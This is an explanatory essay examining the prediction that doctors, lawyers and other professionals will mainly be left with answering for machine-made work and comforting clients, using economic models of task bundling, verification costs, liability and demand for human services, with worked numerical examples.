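# Accountability and Consolation as the Human Work Left in Automated Professions

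## What the prediction says and what its terms mean

Machines do a growing share of the diagnosis, drafting, calculation and coding that professionals once did. Residual work means the tasks left to people after machines take over an occupation's technical tasks. One prediction is that the residual work of doctors, lawyers, auditors and engineers will mainly be to answer for the results and comfort the people affected. The prediction is new, and it combines several claims that economists, lawyers and philosophers usually discuss separately.

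Suppose a machine in a hospital reads a scan of a patient's chest, finds a tumour and drafts a report. A doctor looks over the draft, signs it and tells the patient that it is cancer. If the machine reads such scans better than the doctor does, what did the doctor contribute?

The doctor may still serve as a check on the machine, though a less accurate reader is poorly placed to do so. If the doctor overrules the machine every time they disagree, diagnoses get worse on average, and if the doctor never does, the check changes nothing. The doctor improves the diagnosis only by knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong, and the software may not help with that. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (David Autor and James Manyika, The Atlantic, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, a system for reading chest X-rays. Two clinicians who disagree can talk until they find out why, but a radiologist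 who disagreed with CheXpert could only choose between its statistical best guess and her own judgement. Apart from any checking, the doctor still supplies a signature and a conversation with the patient.

### Where the prediction came from

On 17 June 2025 the New York Times Magazine published "AI Might Take Your Job. Here Are 22 New Ones It Could Give You," by the journalist Robert Capps. Capps sorted the new jobs into trust, integration and taste. Wilser's *The New Jobs That AI Might Create, w/ Robert Capps* lists "legal guarantors" among the trust jobs, next to auditors and ethicists. Capps's first call for the article was to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. Mollick suggested the job of "sin eater", named after the old folk custom in which someone ate a meal beside a corpse to take on the dead person's sins. The blog post *The new position of "sin eater"* describes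 this worker as a legal guarantor, who can be culpable where an AI cannot. It also lists older parallels suggested by readers, such as the "straw director" whom a dodgy company hires to take the blame.

In an interview for Tech Stuff's *TechSupport* (2025), Capps argued that signing off on work means taking responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do: "You can't turn to the AI and blame it when something goes wrong." This is an argument about what responsibility is and includes no data on who will hire whom. Mollick had told Capps that there was no way to name specific jobs. Capps also expected taste, the human choice of what to make, to last longest, so the idea that professionals will be left *mainly* with accountability goes further than the article that made it popular.

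Others soon took the prediction further. In *The Liability Layer* (2025), Vipul Divyanshu, a business student, predicted a small, well-paid class of people who approve the work of AI systems and take responsibility for the consequences. Divyanshu guesses that 10 million such overseers might replace most of America's 90 million non-managerial workers, but nothing in the essay supports the figure. In The Open University's *'Sue me, please'*, Freddie Spindler, a law graduate, saw liability as a selling point for tradespeople, because a human builder has a name and an address to put on a claim form. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, expects firms to employ some people as "meat shields" who answer for the machine-learning systems they supervise.

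### A job as a set of tasks

The usual way to describe what is left of a job when a machine takes part of it comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor, who treat a job as a set of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain that automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines then draw labour back in (the reinstatement effect). The change in employment depends on the combined size of these effects.

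In an invented example, ten doctors in an imaging department each work 40 hours a week and together handle 2,400 scans a week. Each scan takes six minutes to read, two to write up and half a minute to sign. One patient in twenty must be given bad news, which takes half an hour of a doctor's time. Then the hospital buys a machine that reads the scans and drafts the reports. Signing now takes a minute and a half, because the doctor has to look over a draft they didn't write.

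| Hours per week | Before | After, same number of scans | After, twice the scans | Twice the scans and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting reports | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking and signing | 20 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Telling patients | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| New tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 240 | 320 |
| Doctors needed | 10 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

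Signing reports and telling patients the results took up a fifth of the doctors' hours before automation. Afterwards, these tasks take up all their hours, as predicted. But if the number of scans stays the same, the department might need three doctors or six, and it would need all ten again only if the number of scans more than tripled. The prediction is about what the job consists of, so it can come true even if most of the jobs disappear.

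The prediction also assumes that automation will create few new tasks for people besides accountability and consolation. A doctor who works out why the machine misreads images from one make of scanner, for example, is doing technical work. If people end up with a lot of work like that, the prediction is wrong even if automation goes ahead as expected.

The saving also depends on each check taking only a minute and a half. If the doctors read every scan again before signing, checking would take 260 hours instead of 60, and the machine would save only the time spent drafting. Most of the saving in the table comes from the doctor not reading the scan. Divyanshu imagines a senior doctor who oversees 500 machine diagnoses a day instead of doing 50 manual reviews, which leaves less than a minute per diagnosis in an eight-hour day.

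Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the same logic to pay. They order tasks from N − 1 to N by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of value added is N − I, and the total wage bill is that share multiplied by value added. If automation cuts the share from 0.6 to 0.5, value added has to rise by a fifth to keep the wage bill unchanged. On their account, the danger is a "so-so" technology, a machine only slightly better or cheaper than the worker, which displaces people without adding much to output.

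New tasks may not make up for the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement lowered American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. These estimates cover the whole private economy and predate today's AI, so they are a poor guide to the future of any one profession.

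Autor is more hopeful about the tasks left over. In a TED talk about cash machines and bank tellers, he argued that automating some of a job's tasks makes the others more important. He calls this the O-ring principle, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When every part has to work, the value of the whole depends on the weakest one. For example, a perfect reading of a scan does little good if nobody acts on it.

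Work that becomes more important need not become better paid, however. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that expertise is well paid only if the work requires it and few people have it. They compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Lives depend on both, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training. So responsibility by itself does not pay much. If a doctor's signature keeps its price after a machine takes over the reading, a likely reason is that the law lets only licensed doctors sign.

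### Answerability, liability and blame

Suppose the machine missed the tumour, the doctor signed off, and the patient comes back a year later much sicker. A person or firm is accountable for such an outcome if they must explain it and can be sanctioned for it. Accountability has several parts, which different people or firms can bear. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Blame is the moral judgement that someone is at fault, and it may fall on a person who had little control.

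A firm can bear most of the liability. Under the American doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer takes on the whole share of fault that a court assigns to an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews the argument for treating an AI system in the same way. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the hospital), could then not avoid liability by pointing to the machine's autonomy. The law can also treat the system as a product, which shifts liability towards the developer that built it. The European Union applies strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Neither route needs a human sin eater to pay damages. However, Kingsbury notes in *The Future of Everything Is Lies, I Guess* (2026) that one can fine a corporation, "but only humans can apologize or go to jail."

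Answerability is harder to assign. The hospital can publish an inquiry, but someone has to meet the patient and answer further questions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the philosophers Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a strict form of this duty. They argue that a person who sets the rules for an AI agent in advance owes an explanation for what it does, even if that person was not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Applied to the scan, this points less to the doctor who signed than to whoever chose the machine and decided how the hospital would use it.

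The prediction is usually about a named professional, and *Metis AI* (2026) explains why with the idea of "accountability anchoring". Even when a task is trivial for a computer, law and professional practice can require a particular person to bear legal or professional responsibility for it. This seems right as a description of present institutions, but the requirement could disappear if those institutions changed, regardless of how good the machines are.

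Blame seems to need a person most of all. People do get angry with companies, but a company can express remorse or shame only through a person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does because nobody can predict it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places John Danaher's "retribution gap" in the same debate. Danaher worries that people will want to punish someone for the harm a machine does and find no fitting target. Punishing the machine would not solve this. AI practitioners interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) could not picture how anyone would sanction a machine, and the paper warns that accountability may instead shift away from those who are really responsible.

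The writer Dan Davies, whom the investor Tunguz quotes, says people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they are able to change it. A doctor with a minute per scan can be sued, or blamed by a furious family, but by this standard is hardly accountable, because a minute leaves little chance to change the decision.

### Consolation

Consolation is comfort given to a person facing loss, fear or bad news, and it includes presence, attention and apology. It differs from empathetic wording, which only sounds caring. A machine can write "I'm so sorry, this must be frightening" as often as anyone likes without giving anything up. A doctor who says the same sentence, perhaps less well, has also come into the room and put off other work to be there, and will notice when the patient stops listening.

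The definition does not settle whether a machine can console. A frightened person who reads kind words on a screen may well feel better, and it would be strange to deny that they were comforted. But it is unclear whether attention counts when giving it requires no sacrifice, or whether an apology means anything from a machine that is not at fault and has nothing to lose.

Apologising involves both consolation and accountability. A patient whose tumour was missed may want to hear "I should have caught this" from someone for whom it is true. If the doctor never really read the scan, it is unclear who that would be.

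### How far things have gone, and four views of what follows

The change is uneven across occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that employment of professional translators in the United States had fallen modestly as translation software became good and common. They also thought AI would likely automate many core roles in coding and medical diagnosis. Some of the jobs Kingsbury described in April 2026 already exist. Meta employs people to review the decisions of its automated moderation systems, and courts penalise lawyers who file falsehoods that a language model wrote.

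There are four competing views of where this leads. The first is that doctors will stay because somebody must still decide and answer for the work, and a machine cannot take responsibility, in fact or in law. The second is that they will stay because patients want to hear the news from a human being and will pay for it. The economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. Sceptics reply that the doctor's role will become nominal, and that doctors will serve as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they could barely influence. The bleakest view for the professions is that hospitals will need very few doctors either to take responsibility or to comfort patients, because firms and insurers will absorb the liability and machines will do more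 of the explaining and comforting.

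## The case that someone must decide and answer for the work

A hospital may want one person to read scans, decide and sign, even if its machine reads them better than its doctors do. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, has made the fullest case for this, and much of it would still hold if the machines improved further. He argues that some jobs are expensive to split into separate tasks, and that organisations need people whom others can sue, fire or blame.

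### Strong and weak bundles

Employers buy tasks bundled into jobs. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can give the AI as an aid to a worker who still does both tasks, or it can let the AI do its task alone and pay a person only for the other one. The second option saves more of the worker's time, but splitting tasks that one person used to combine is costly for the firm.

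Suppose a doctor costs $3 a minute and, with a machine's help, spends six minutes on each patient, reading the scan and deciding what to do. That costs $18. If the machine reads the scan alone for $1 and the doctor spends two minutes on the decision, the total is $7, so splitting the job saves $11 before any cost of the split itself. But a doctor who hasn't read the scan needs time to catch up, and some cases come back because they should never have gone to the machine. If these problems cost $4 a patient, the hospital splits the job, and the bundle of tasks is weak. If they cost $15, the bundle is strong, and the doctor keeps both tasks even though the machine could read the scan alone.

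When the bundle is weak, the human job narrows. Garicano and colleagues find that machines then displace workers if demand is inelastic enough, meaning that making scans cheaper doesn't greatly increase the number sold. When the bundle is strong, AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker, who still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

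*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, lists what makes it hard to split a job between AI and people. One cause is unpredictable demand. A hospital could send routine patients to the machine if it knew in advance who they were, but it often finds out only halfway through. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needs people to notice what customers leave unsaid and to keep bad exchanges off social media. A senior manager there said that constantly switching between AI and staff would take too much coordination.

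Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the notes interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.

The remaining cause is joint liability. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out that when several inputs produce one output, it is hard to tell what each contributed. If a machine drafts an audit, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell whose mistake it was. Garicano says that banks, regulators and clients need someone to blame. His example of a strong bundle is the accountant, who applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal exposure. Bookkeeping clerks have a weak bundle, and American officials expect their numbers to fall while the number of accountants grows.

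Liability seems the weakest of these reasons. Spillovers and unpredictable demand favour having one person do both tasks because that improves the work. Liability only favours having a named person responsible for the work, and a hospital could name a doctor who hadn't read anything.

Better records may also make it easier to separate the machine's mistakes from the person's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, proposes scoring the record of an agent's actions by the fraction of the initial uncertainty about a loss's cause that it removes. If a loss has four equally likely causes and the record rules out two, the uncertainty falls from two bits to one, and the score is 0.5. A record with a score near 1 would remove most of the difficulty that Alchian and Demsetz described.

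Automation can weaken a bundle of tasks in another way. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm designing jobs weighs the skill that a broad job demands against the hand-offs that narrow jobs require. It may combine two tasks so that a highly skilled worker doesn't sit idle during a hand-off. If AI takes over one task and leaves only the checking, the job needs less skill, so an idle worker costs less and the firm has less reason to keep the tasks together.

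The protection may not reach everyone in a profession, either. The economist Joshua Gans finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) that a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. A hospital, for example, might keep the consultant but lose the trainee who did the first readings.

### Residual decision rights

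Garicano thinks that bundling understates the case for people, because an organisation also has to settle conflicts between its members. His example is a building contract that sets a March deadline but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Whoever settles the matter is using what the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called residual decision rights, the authority to decide whatever contracts and procedures leave open. Hospitals face the same problem when two wards want the last intensive-care bed and no protocol covers the case.

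A machine could probably propose a sensible schedule for the wall. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow, Garicano doubts that the electrician and the plumber would tell it the truth or accept its schedule. Arrow argued that a buyer cannot inspect information before paying for it, because anyone who has inspected it already has it. People who hold information also have reasons to distort it, as an electrician might exaggerate how long a job will take. Trust keeps them honest, but Arrow thought nobody could easily buy it. Garicano understands trust as the expectation that the other side will lose reputation if it cheats, and will still be around to bear the loss.

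Garicano takes the hold-up problem from Oliver Williamson. Elon Musk's xAI could have gone elsewhere before it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Once it had sunk billions into the site, the city could demand concessions, and it did. A manager handling such a relationship has a reputation with people she will deal with again, and her firm can fire her if she fails. Garicano says an AI agent has neither of these stakes.

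On his account, the person who decides must know things that others reveal only to someone they trust, bear the consequences and make the decision legitimate. He regards meetings as largely "rituals of procedural fairness", since people put up with decisions they dislike if the process looks fair and the decider answers for the result. He added in a talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), that people who cannot judge an outcome judge the process instead. This fits the professions well, because few patients, for example, can tell whether a treatment decision was right.

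However, Arrow and Williamson support a narrower conclusion than Garicano draws from them. They give reasons to deal with a party that has something to lose and will be around later, and a hospital fits that description at least as well as a doctor. The case for having a person decide is stronger when somebody has to hear out both wards and refuse one of them. Even then, a single manager could settle disputes for a department where machines did everything else. Garicano expects work built on authority and relationships to keep a double-digit share of all work, but that is a forecast, and the argument about residual decision rights would hold even if far fewer people did such work.

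### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a bolder prediction, that income will move towards those who check machines' work and stand behind it. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience

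Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. The delay before an error comes to light matters because the person who approved the work remains exposed until then. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment can take years to fail. Experienced people check work faster, but they charge more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns two and a half times the wage, the cost of checking rises by a quarter.

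Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks. Machines do 80 of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check the results of 50, of which 40 are among the machines' 80. Catalini and colleagues name the four resulting groups:

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is cheaper | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 40 tasks |
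| Person is cheaper | Human Artisan Zone: 10 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 10 tasks |

They define the "Measurability Gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, here 80% minus 50%, or 30 points. The gap understates the danger in this example, because machines can cheaply do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check. As computing power grows, machines can do more tasks cheaply, but few additional tasks become affordable to check.

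Competition pushes the price of work that machines do well down towards the cost of computing. The ability to check the work and the willingness to pay if it fails remain scarce. In medicine and structural engineering, Catalini and colleagues write, "The doctor or engineer is paid not to do the work", but to spot-check it and underwrite it. They expect software companies to compete in the same way, by selling outcomes they guarantee, which requires expert checkers and enough capital to cover failures.

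A firm will pay for checking only if unchecked errors cost it money. In the model, it chooses a verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

Here C(B) is spending on verification, L is the amount of machine work, s(B) is the share of that work people can verify, and τ measures how closely the machines' behaviour matches what people want. The term ℓ is what the firm pays for unverified failures. When ℓ is close to zero, checking is almost pure expense, and firms cut it to the minimum. So the predicted income for underwriters depends on courts, regulators, insurers or customers making failure expensive.

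The argument also depends on people continuing to do the checking, which Catalini and colleagues come close to assuming in their model. They argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That is plausible for two copies of one model, but less so for a test that runs the code. They count any check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, as execution rather than verification, so what they still call verification is human almost by definition. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts who check machines produce the data later used to train their replacements.

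The paper offers equations and predictions but doesn't estimate how fast the cost to verify is changing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, liked many of its ideas but wondered in *Import AI 447* whether the theory sections were "theory slop" partly written by AI (Clark, 2026). Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" and credit themselves with the intent and the verification.

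### What the signatory has to lose

Suppose checking a machine's work costs $400 and cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so it is worth doing. Whether it happens depends on who decides and what they stand to lose. A human signatory is the named, usually licensed person whose approval the law requires before work takes effect. If this person has only $50,000 at stake, the check saves them 0.1% of $50,000, or $50, so they sign without checking.

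Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He calls people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. A person whose assets y are less than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

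Under strict liability, the signatory in the example needs $400,000 at stake before the check pays for itself, because 0.1% of $400,000 is $400. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would regard skipping the check as careless, checking removes the whole 0.2% risk of having to pay, and $200,000 at stake is enough.

| Who decides whether to check | What the check saves them | Do they check? |
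|---|---|---|
| Firm that can pay the whole loss | $1,000 | Yes |
| Signatory with $50,000, strict liability | $50 | No |
| Signatory with $50,000, negligence rule | $100 | No |
| Fully insured signatory, insurer sees the check | $1,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured signatory, insurer cannot see it | $0 | No |
| Signatory with $50,000 and a licence at risk, negligence rule | $500 | Yes |

Insurance can therefore solve the problem or make it worse. A fair premium for full cover is $2,000 without the check and $1,000 with it, so an insurer that can tell the difference gives the signatory the right incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calculates that with only $500,000 of cover, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers the premium by $500, which would still be enough here. But if the insurer cannot observe the check, the premium stays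 the same and a fully insured signatory gains nothing by checking. Signatories also have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since 95% of the premium would pay for losses beyond their own means, so the law may have to compel them.

Shavell notes that insurers find it easier to verify safety equipment than behaviour. An insurer can confirm that a hospital has installed a second scan-reading system, but will struggle to tell whether a doctor studied an image or just clicked through. An agent's activity records may not help much, because they show what the machine did, not how carefully the doctor looked. Insurers could therefore find it easier to price the risk of the machine's errors than the risk of careless supervision.

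A licence gives people without much money more to lose. Suppose it is worth $2,000,000 in future earnings, and a careless signatory has a one-in-ten chance of losing it after a serious loss. That adds $200,000 to the $50,000 already at stake, and under the negligence rule the check now saves $500. The threat is weaker for a doctor close to retirement, and it would weaken for everyone if machines lowered the pay for signing, because the licence would be worth less. Prison can deter even a signatory with no assets and no career, though Shavell points out that criminal sanctions are costly for society to impose.

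All this favours accountable firms over accountable individuals, at least where money is the main sanction. A hospital that can pay the full loss has reason to check even when no one's licence is at risk. It can also learn more from its mistakes. With 10,000 such cases a year, it would expect about 20 losses without the check and 10 with it, enough to see whether checking works. A doctor with 50 cases a year would expect one loss in ten years without the check and one in twenty with it.

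Firms can be judgment proof as well. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. Holding an employer liable for its staff directly makes them more careful only if the employer can observe how careful they are.

Getting employees to take care may also become more expensive. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that sees whether the work succeeded but cannot write effort into a contract or make the worker pay for failure. Suppose careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $50 in effort, while careless work costs $30 and succeeds nine times in ten. If the firm pays only for success, a careful worker gains the payment minus $50, and a careless one gains, on average, 90% of the payment, minus $30. The firm must therefore pay at least $200 to make care worthwhile for the worker.

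Then AI cuts the cost of effort to $45 for careful work and $15 for passable work, because it helps more with passable work. The payment that makes care worthwhile rises to $300. Fahn and colleagues show that a firm may respond by giving up on careful work and redesigning jobs around passable output, with less verification, less responsibility and lower pay. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite for people who verify. The assumption about effort rests partly on studies of writing and customer support, which are quite different from surgery or audit. Still, a law that requires a signature doesn't stop a firm from paying the signer too little to check the work carefully.

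### Could institutions be rebuilt for machines?

Garicano concedes that AI could in principle gain the standing that human managers have. He says that company registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build, and that AI has no equivalents. A reader who replied to his essay on Silicon Continent objected that this infrastructure is "a policy artifact, not a law of nature", and that people are already adapting parts of it. The reader added that a bundle is strong only until splitting it becomes cheap. A system that remembers context between sessions and handles unpredictable requests would make splitting cheaper. In the hospital example, the cost of splitting could fall from $15 to $4 without any change in the law.

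Garicano accepts much of this. In his talk for Markus' Academy, he described unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. If coordination costs fall, little of each job remains, more people can do what is left, and the extra pay disappears.

The financial part of accountability looks fairly easy to rebuild. A legislature could register an AI system and require its owner to deposit $1,000,000 against claims, a rule much like the minimum asset requirements that Shavell analyses. The $400 check would then be worth doing, but the incentive would act on the owner, whose money is at risk. Victims could collect without anyone deciding whether the machine is a legal person. A regulator could also withdraw a system's licence in every hospital at once, which might frighten its developer more than losing one licence frightens a doctor.

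Legitimacy would be harder to supply, because a deposit doesn't give the ward that lost the bed anyone to argue with. Garicano mentions that when a product launch fails at the speaker company Sonos, the chief executive loses the job and the organisation moves on. If a hospital replaced a failed system with its next version, patients and staff might not consider the matter closed. But that depends on what people will accept from a machine, which could change.

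## The case that clients want a human being

A patient may want to hear bad news from a doctor even if a machine made the diagnosis, the hospital carries the liability and no law requires a doctor's signature. If enough people would pay for that, doctors would keep some of their work however good machines became at medicine. Imas extends this idea to the whole economy in *What will be scarce?* (2026), arguing that when machines make most things cheaply, people will spend more of their money on things they value partly because a human provides them.

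### From cheaper goods to human services

Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today, although Americans eat at least as much. Machinery made food cheap, but people could eat only so much more of it. They spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries.

Imas expects AI to lower the price of whatever machines can produce. Falling prices make people richer in real terms even if their pay stays the same. As people get richer, their demand for some things grows faster than their income. Economists say these things have an income elasticity above one. Imas thinks this is true of the relational sector, in which he includes nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers as well as craftsmen and performers.

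Suppose a household spends $80 on things machines can make and $20 on human services, and automation halves the price of the machine-made things. The household's old purchases now cost $60, so its $100 buys 67% more. If it buys 67% more of everything, it spends $33 on human services. If human services have an income elasticity of 1.2, it buys 80% more of them and spends $36.

| | Machine-made things | Human services |
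|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $80 | $20 |
| After, income elasticity of human services 1.0 | $67 | $33 |
| After, income elasticity 1.2 | $64 | $36 |
| After, income elasticity 1.5 | $60 | $40 |

Most of the shift in this example is a price effect known as Baumol's cost disease, in which human services take a larger share of spending because everything else got cheaper. The example exaggerates this effect by assuming that people don't switch to whatever has become cheaper. Imas puts more weight on the income effect, which would operate even if automation cut all prices equally. But the income effect can be small. If the price of human services also halved, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise their share only from 20% to 22%.

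A growing human sector doesn't guarantee that workers as a whole do well. Say wages originally made up half of the $80 and all of the $20, or $60 in total. If machine-made things then need no workers, an elasticity of 1.2 leaves $36 in wages, and $64 goes to the owners of the machines. Spending on human services nearly doubles, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 36%.

Imas accepts that this could happen. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even hold steady. He also says that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income, and that the argument works best for rich countries. Countries that depend on producing commodities for rich ones may fare worse.

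The example also assumes that the machines' owners spend their money as everyone else does. Imas had earlier described how an economy could shrink if the owners already had all they wanted and displaced workers had nothing to spend. He now thinks this is less likely because demand for human services is hard to satisfy. But he said in an interview for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the hopeful outcome depends on how fast the change comes.

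### How much rising incomes explain

Imas's main historical evidence comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020), which covers 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States, with an average of 42 years of data each. They estimated how employment in farming and in services, relative to manufacturing, responded to prices and to real consumption. They then calculated how much of the predicted change within countries each factor would produce alone.

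For farming, income effects alone produced 98% of the predicted variation and price effects 2%. For services, the figures were 84% and 27%, which add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. Even if we attribute all of the overlap to prices, incomes still explain 73%. Imas's figure of over 75% matches the abstract of an earlier draft by Comin and colleagues.

These percentages describe what the model predicts, and the model accounts for 97% of the variation in farm employment but only 57% in services. The economist Timo Boppart, who used American data and a different model of demand, found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. Still, the finding that richer people shift their spending towards services seems solid. Comin and colleagues found similar patterns among households in the United States and India, two countries with very different incomes.

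The bigger problem for Imas is that the American household data count housing, utilities and television subscriptions as services, along with health care and eating out, so spending can shift towards services without anyone paying for human company. The income elasticity of services also falls as they take up more of the budget. Comin and colleagues put it at 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 and 1.04 for the Netherlands. Relational services might have further to grow because they make up only part of the category, but the study doesn't measure them separately.

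Imas also looks at what rich households buy. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. But people can buy labour-intensive products without caring about the labour. Parents who pay for private schooling may want the teacher's attention, or they may want better exam results, however those are achieved. The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, also objects that new machine-made products could absorb the extra spending.

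Imas's favourite business example has a similar weakness. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and the return of "great seats" with getting customers to stay. Only the notes clearly need a person, and a shop can offer comfortable seats without them.

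### What exclusivity adds

Imas uses an idea from the literary scholar René Girard to explain why demand for human-made things would keep growing once people are rich. Girard thought that people want things partly because others want them. This desire is comparative, so having more doesn't satisfy it for long. If AI makes ordinary goods abundant, people may turn to things that are scarce because a particular person made them.

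Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, turn this into a formula:

what I will pay = my own value + α × expected excess desire of those shut out

Excess desire is how much more the keenest excluded person values the object than I do, or zero if nobody excluded values it more. The weight α measures how much I enjoy having what they can't. If a print is worth $4 to me and $7 to someone who can't buy it, and α is 0.5, I will pay $4 plus half of the $3 difference, or $5.50. If the other person values it at $3, excess desire is zero and I will pay only $4.

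They tested the idea in four experiments, all with real money:

| Participants | Object | What the experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | Custom T-shirt | Barred some people at random from buying | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 274, in a laboratory | Custom T-shirt, sold by auction | Barred some people at random from bidding | Average bid rose by $0.78 |
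| 446, online | Art print | Raised the number of others they might bar from one to three | Average offer rose by $0.68 if the others wanted it at least as much, with no significant change if they wanted it less |
| 100, online | Art print | Said that only 60 would get the chance to buy | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

Willingness to pay rose by half in the last of these experiments, from $4 to $6, although Imas writes in the essay that it nearly doubled in what appears to be the same experiment. In that experiment, 53% of participants offered more when others might be excluded, 25% offered the same and 22% offered less. Still, the third experiment is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because exclusion raised offers only when the people left out might have wanted the print as much or more.

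Imas connects this to AI through an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to that of AI-generated work. Imas concludes that people see AI work as reproducible however few copies exist. The essay gives no sample size, and he later described the result differently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies, one or 500, made no difference to the price of the AI print.

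People also don't always pay more for human work, even when they say they prefer it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the opening of a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated and asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. People rated the AI-labelled story lower but offered as much to finish it. Almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. A short story is very different from a cancer diagnosis, but the result is a reason to distrust surveys that only ask people whether they would prefer a human.

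### A doctor who only talks to patients

Many critics of the essay took Imas to be predicting an economy of artists and performers. He told Lichtenberg that these were "red herrings" and that existing jobs would become more relational as machines took over the rest of the work. In the interview with Patel, his main example was a doctor, who now fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and spends only part of the day with patients. Imas imagines automating everything except giving the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients will pay more to keep a person in that role, he counts the job as relational.

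He admits that nobody knows which jobs would pass this test: "We don't have any data." He proposes a conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a service that differ in features and price. A hospital could offer a scan diagnosed and explained by a machine for $40, or the same scan and diagnosis explained by a doctor for $130. If the doctor costs $3 a minute, the extra $90 just covers a half-hour conversation. Researchers could vary the price to find out how many patients would pay at least that much.

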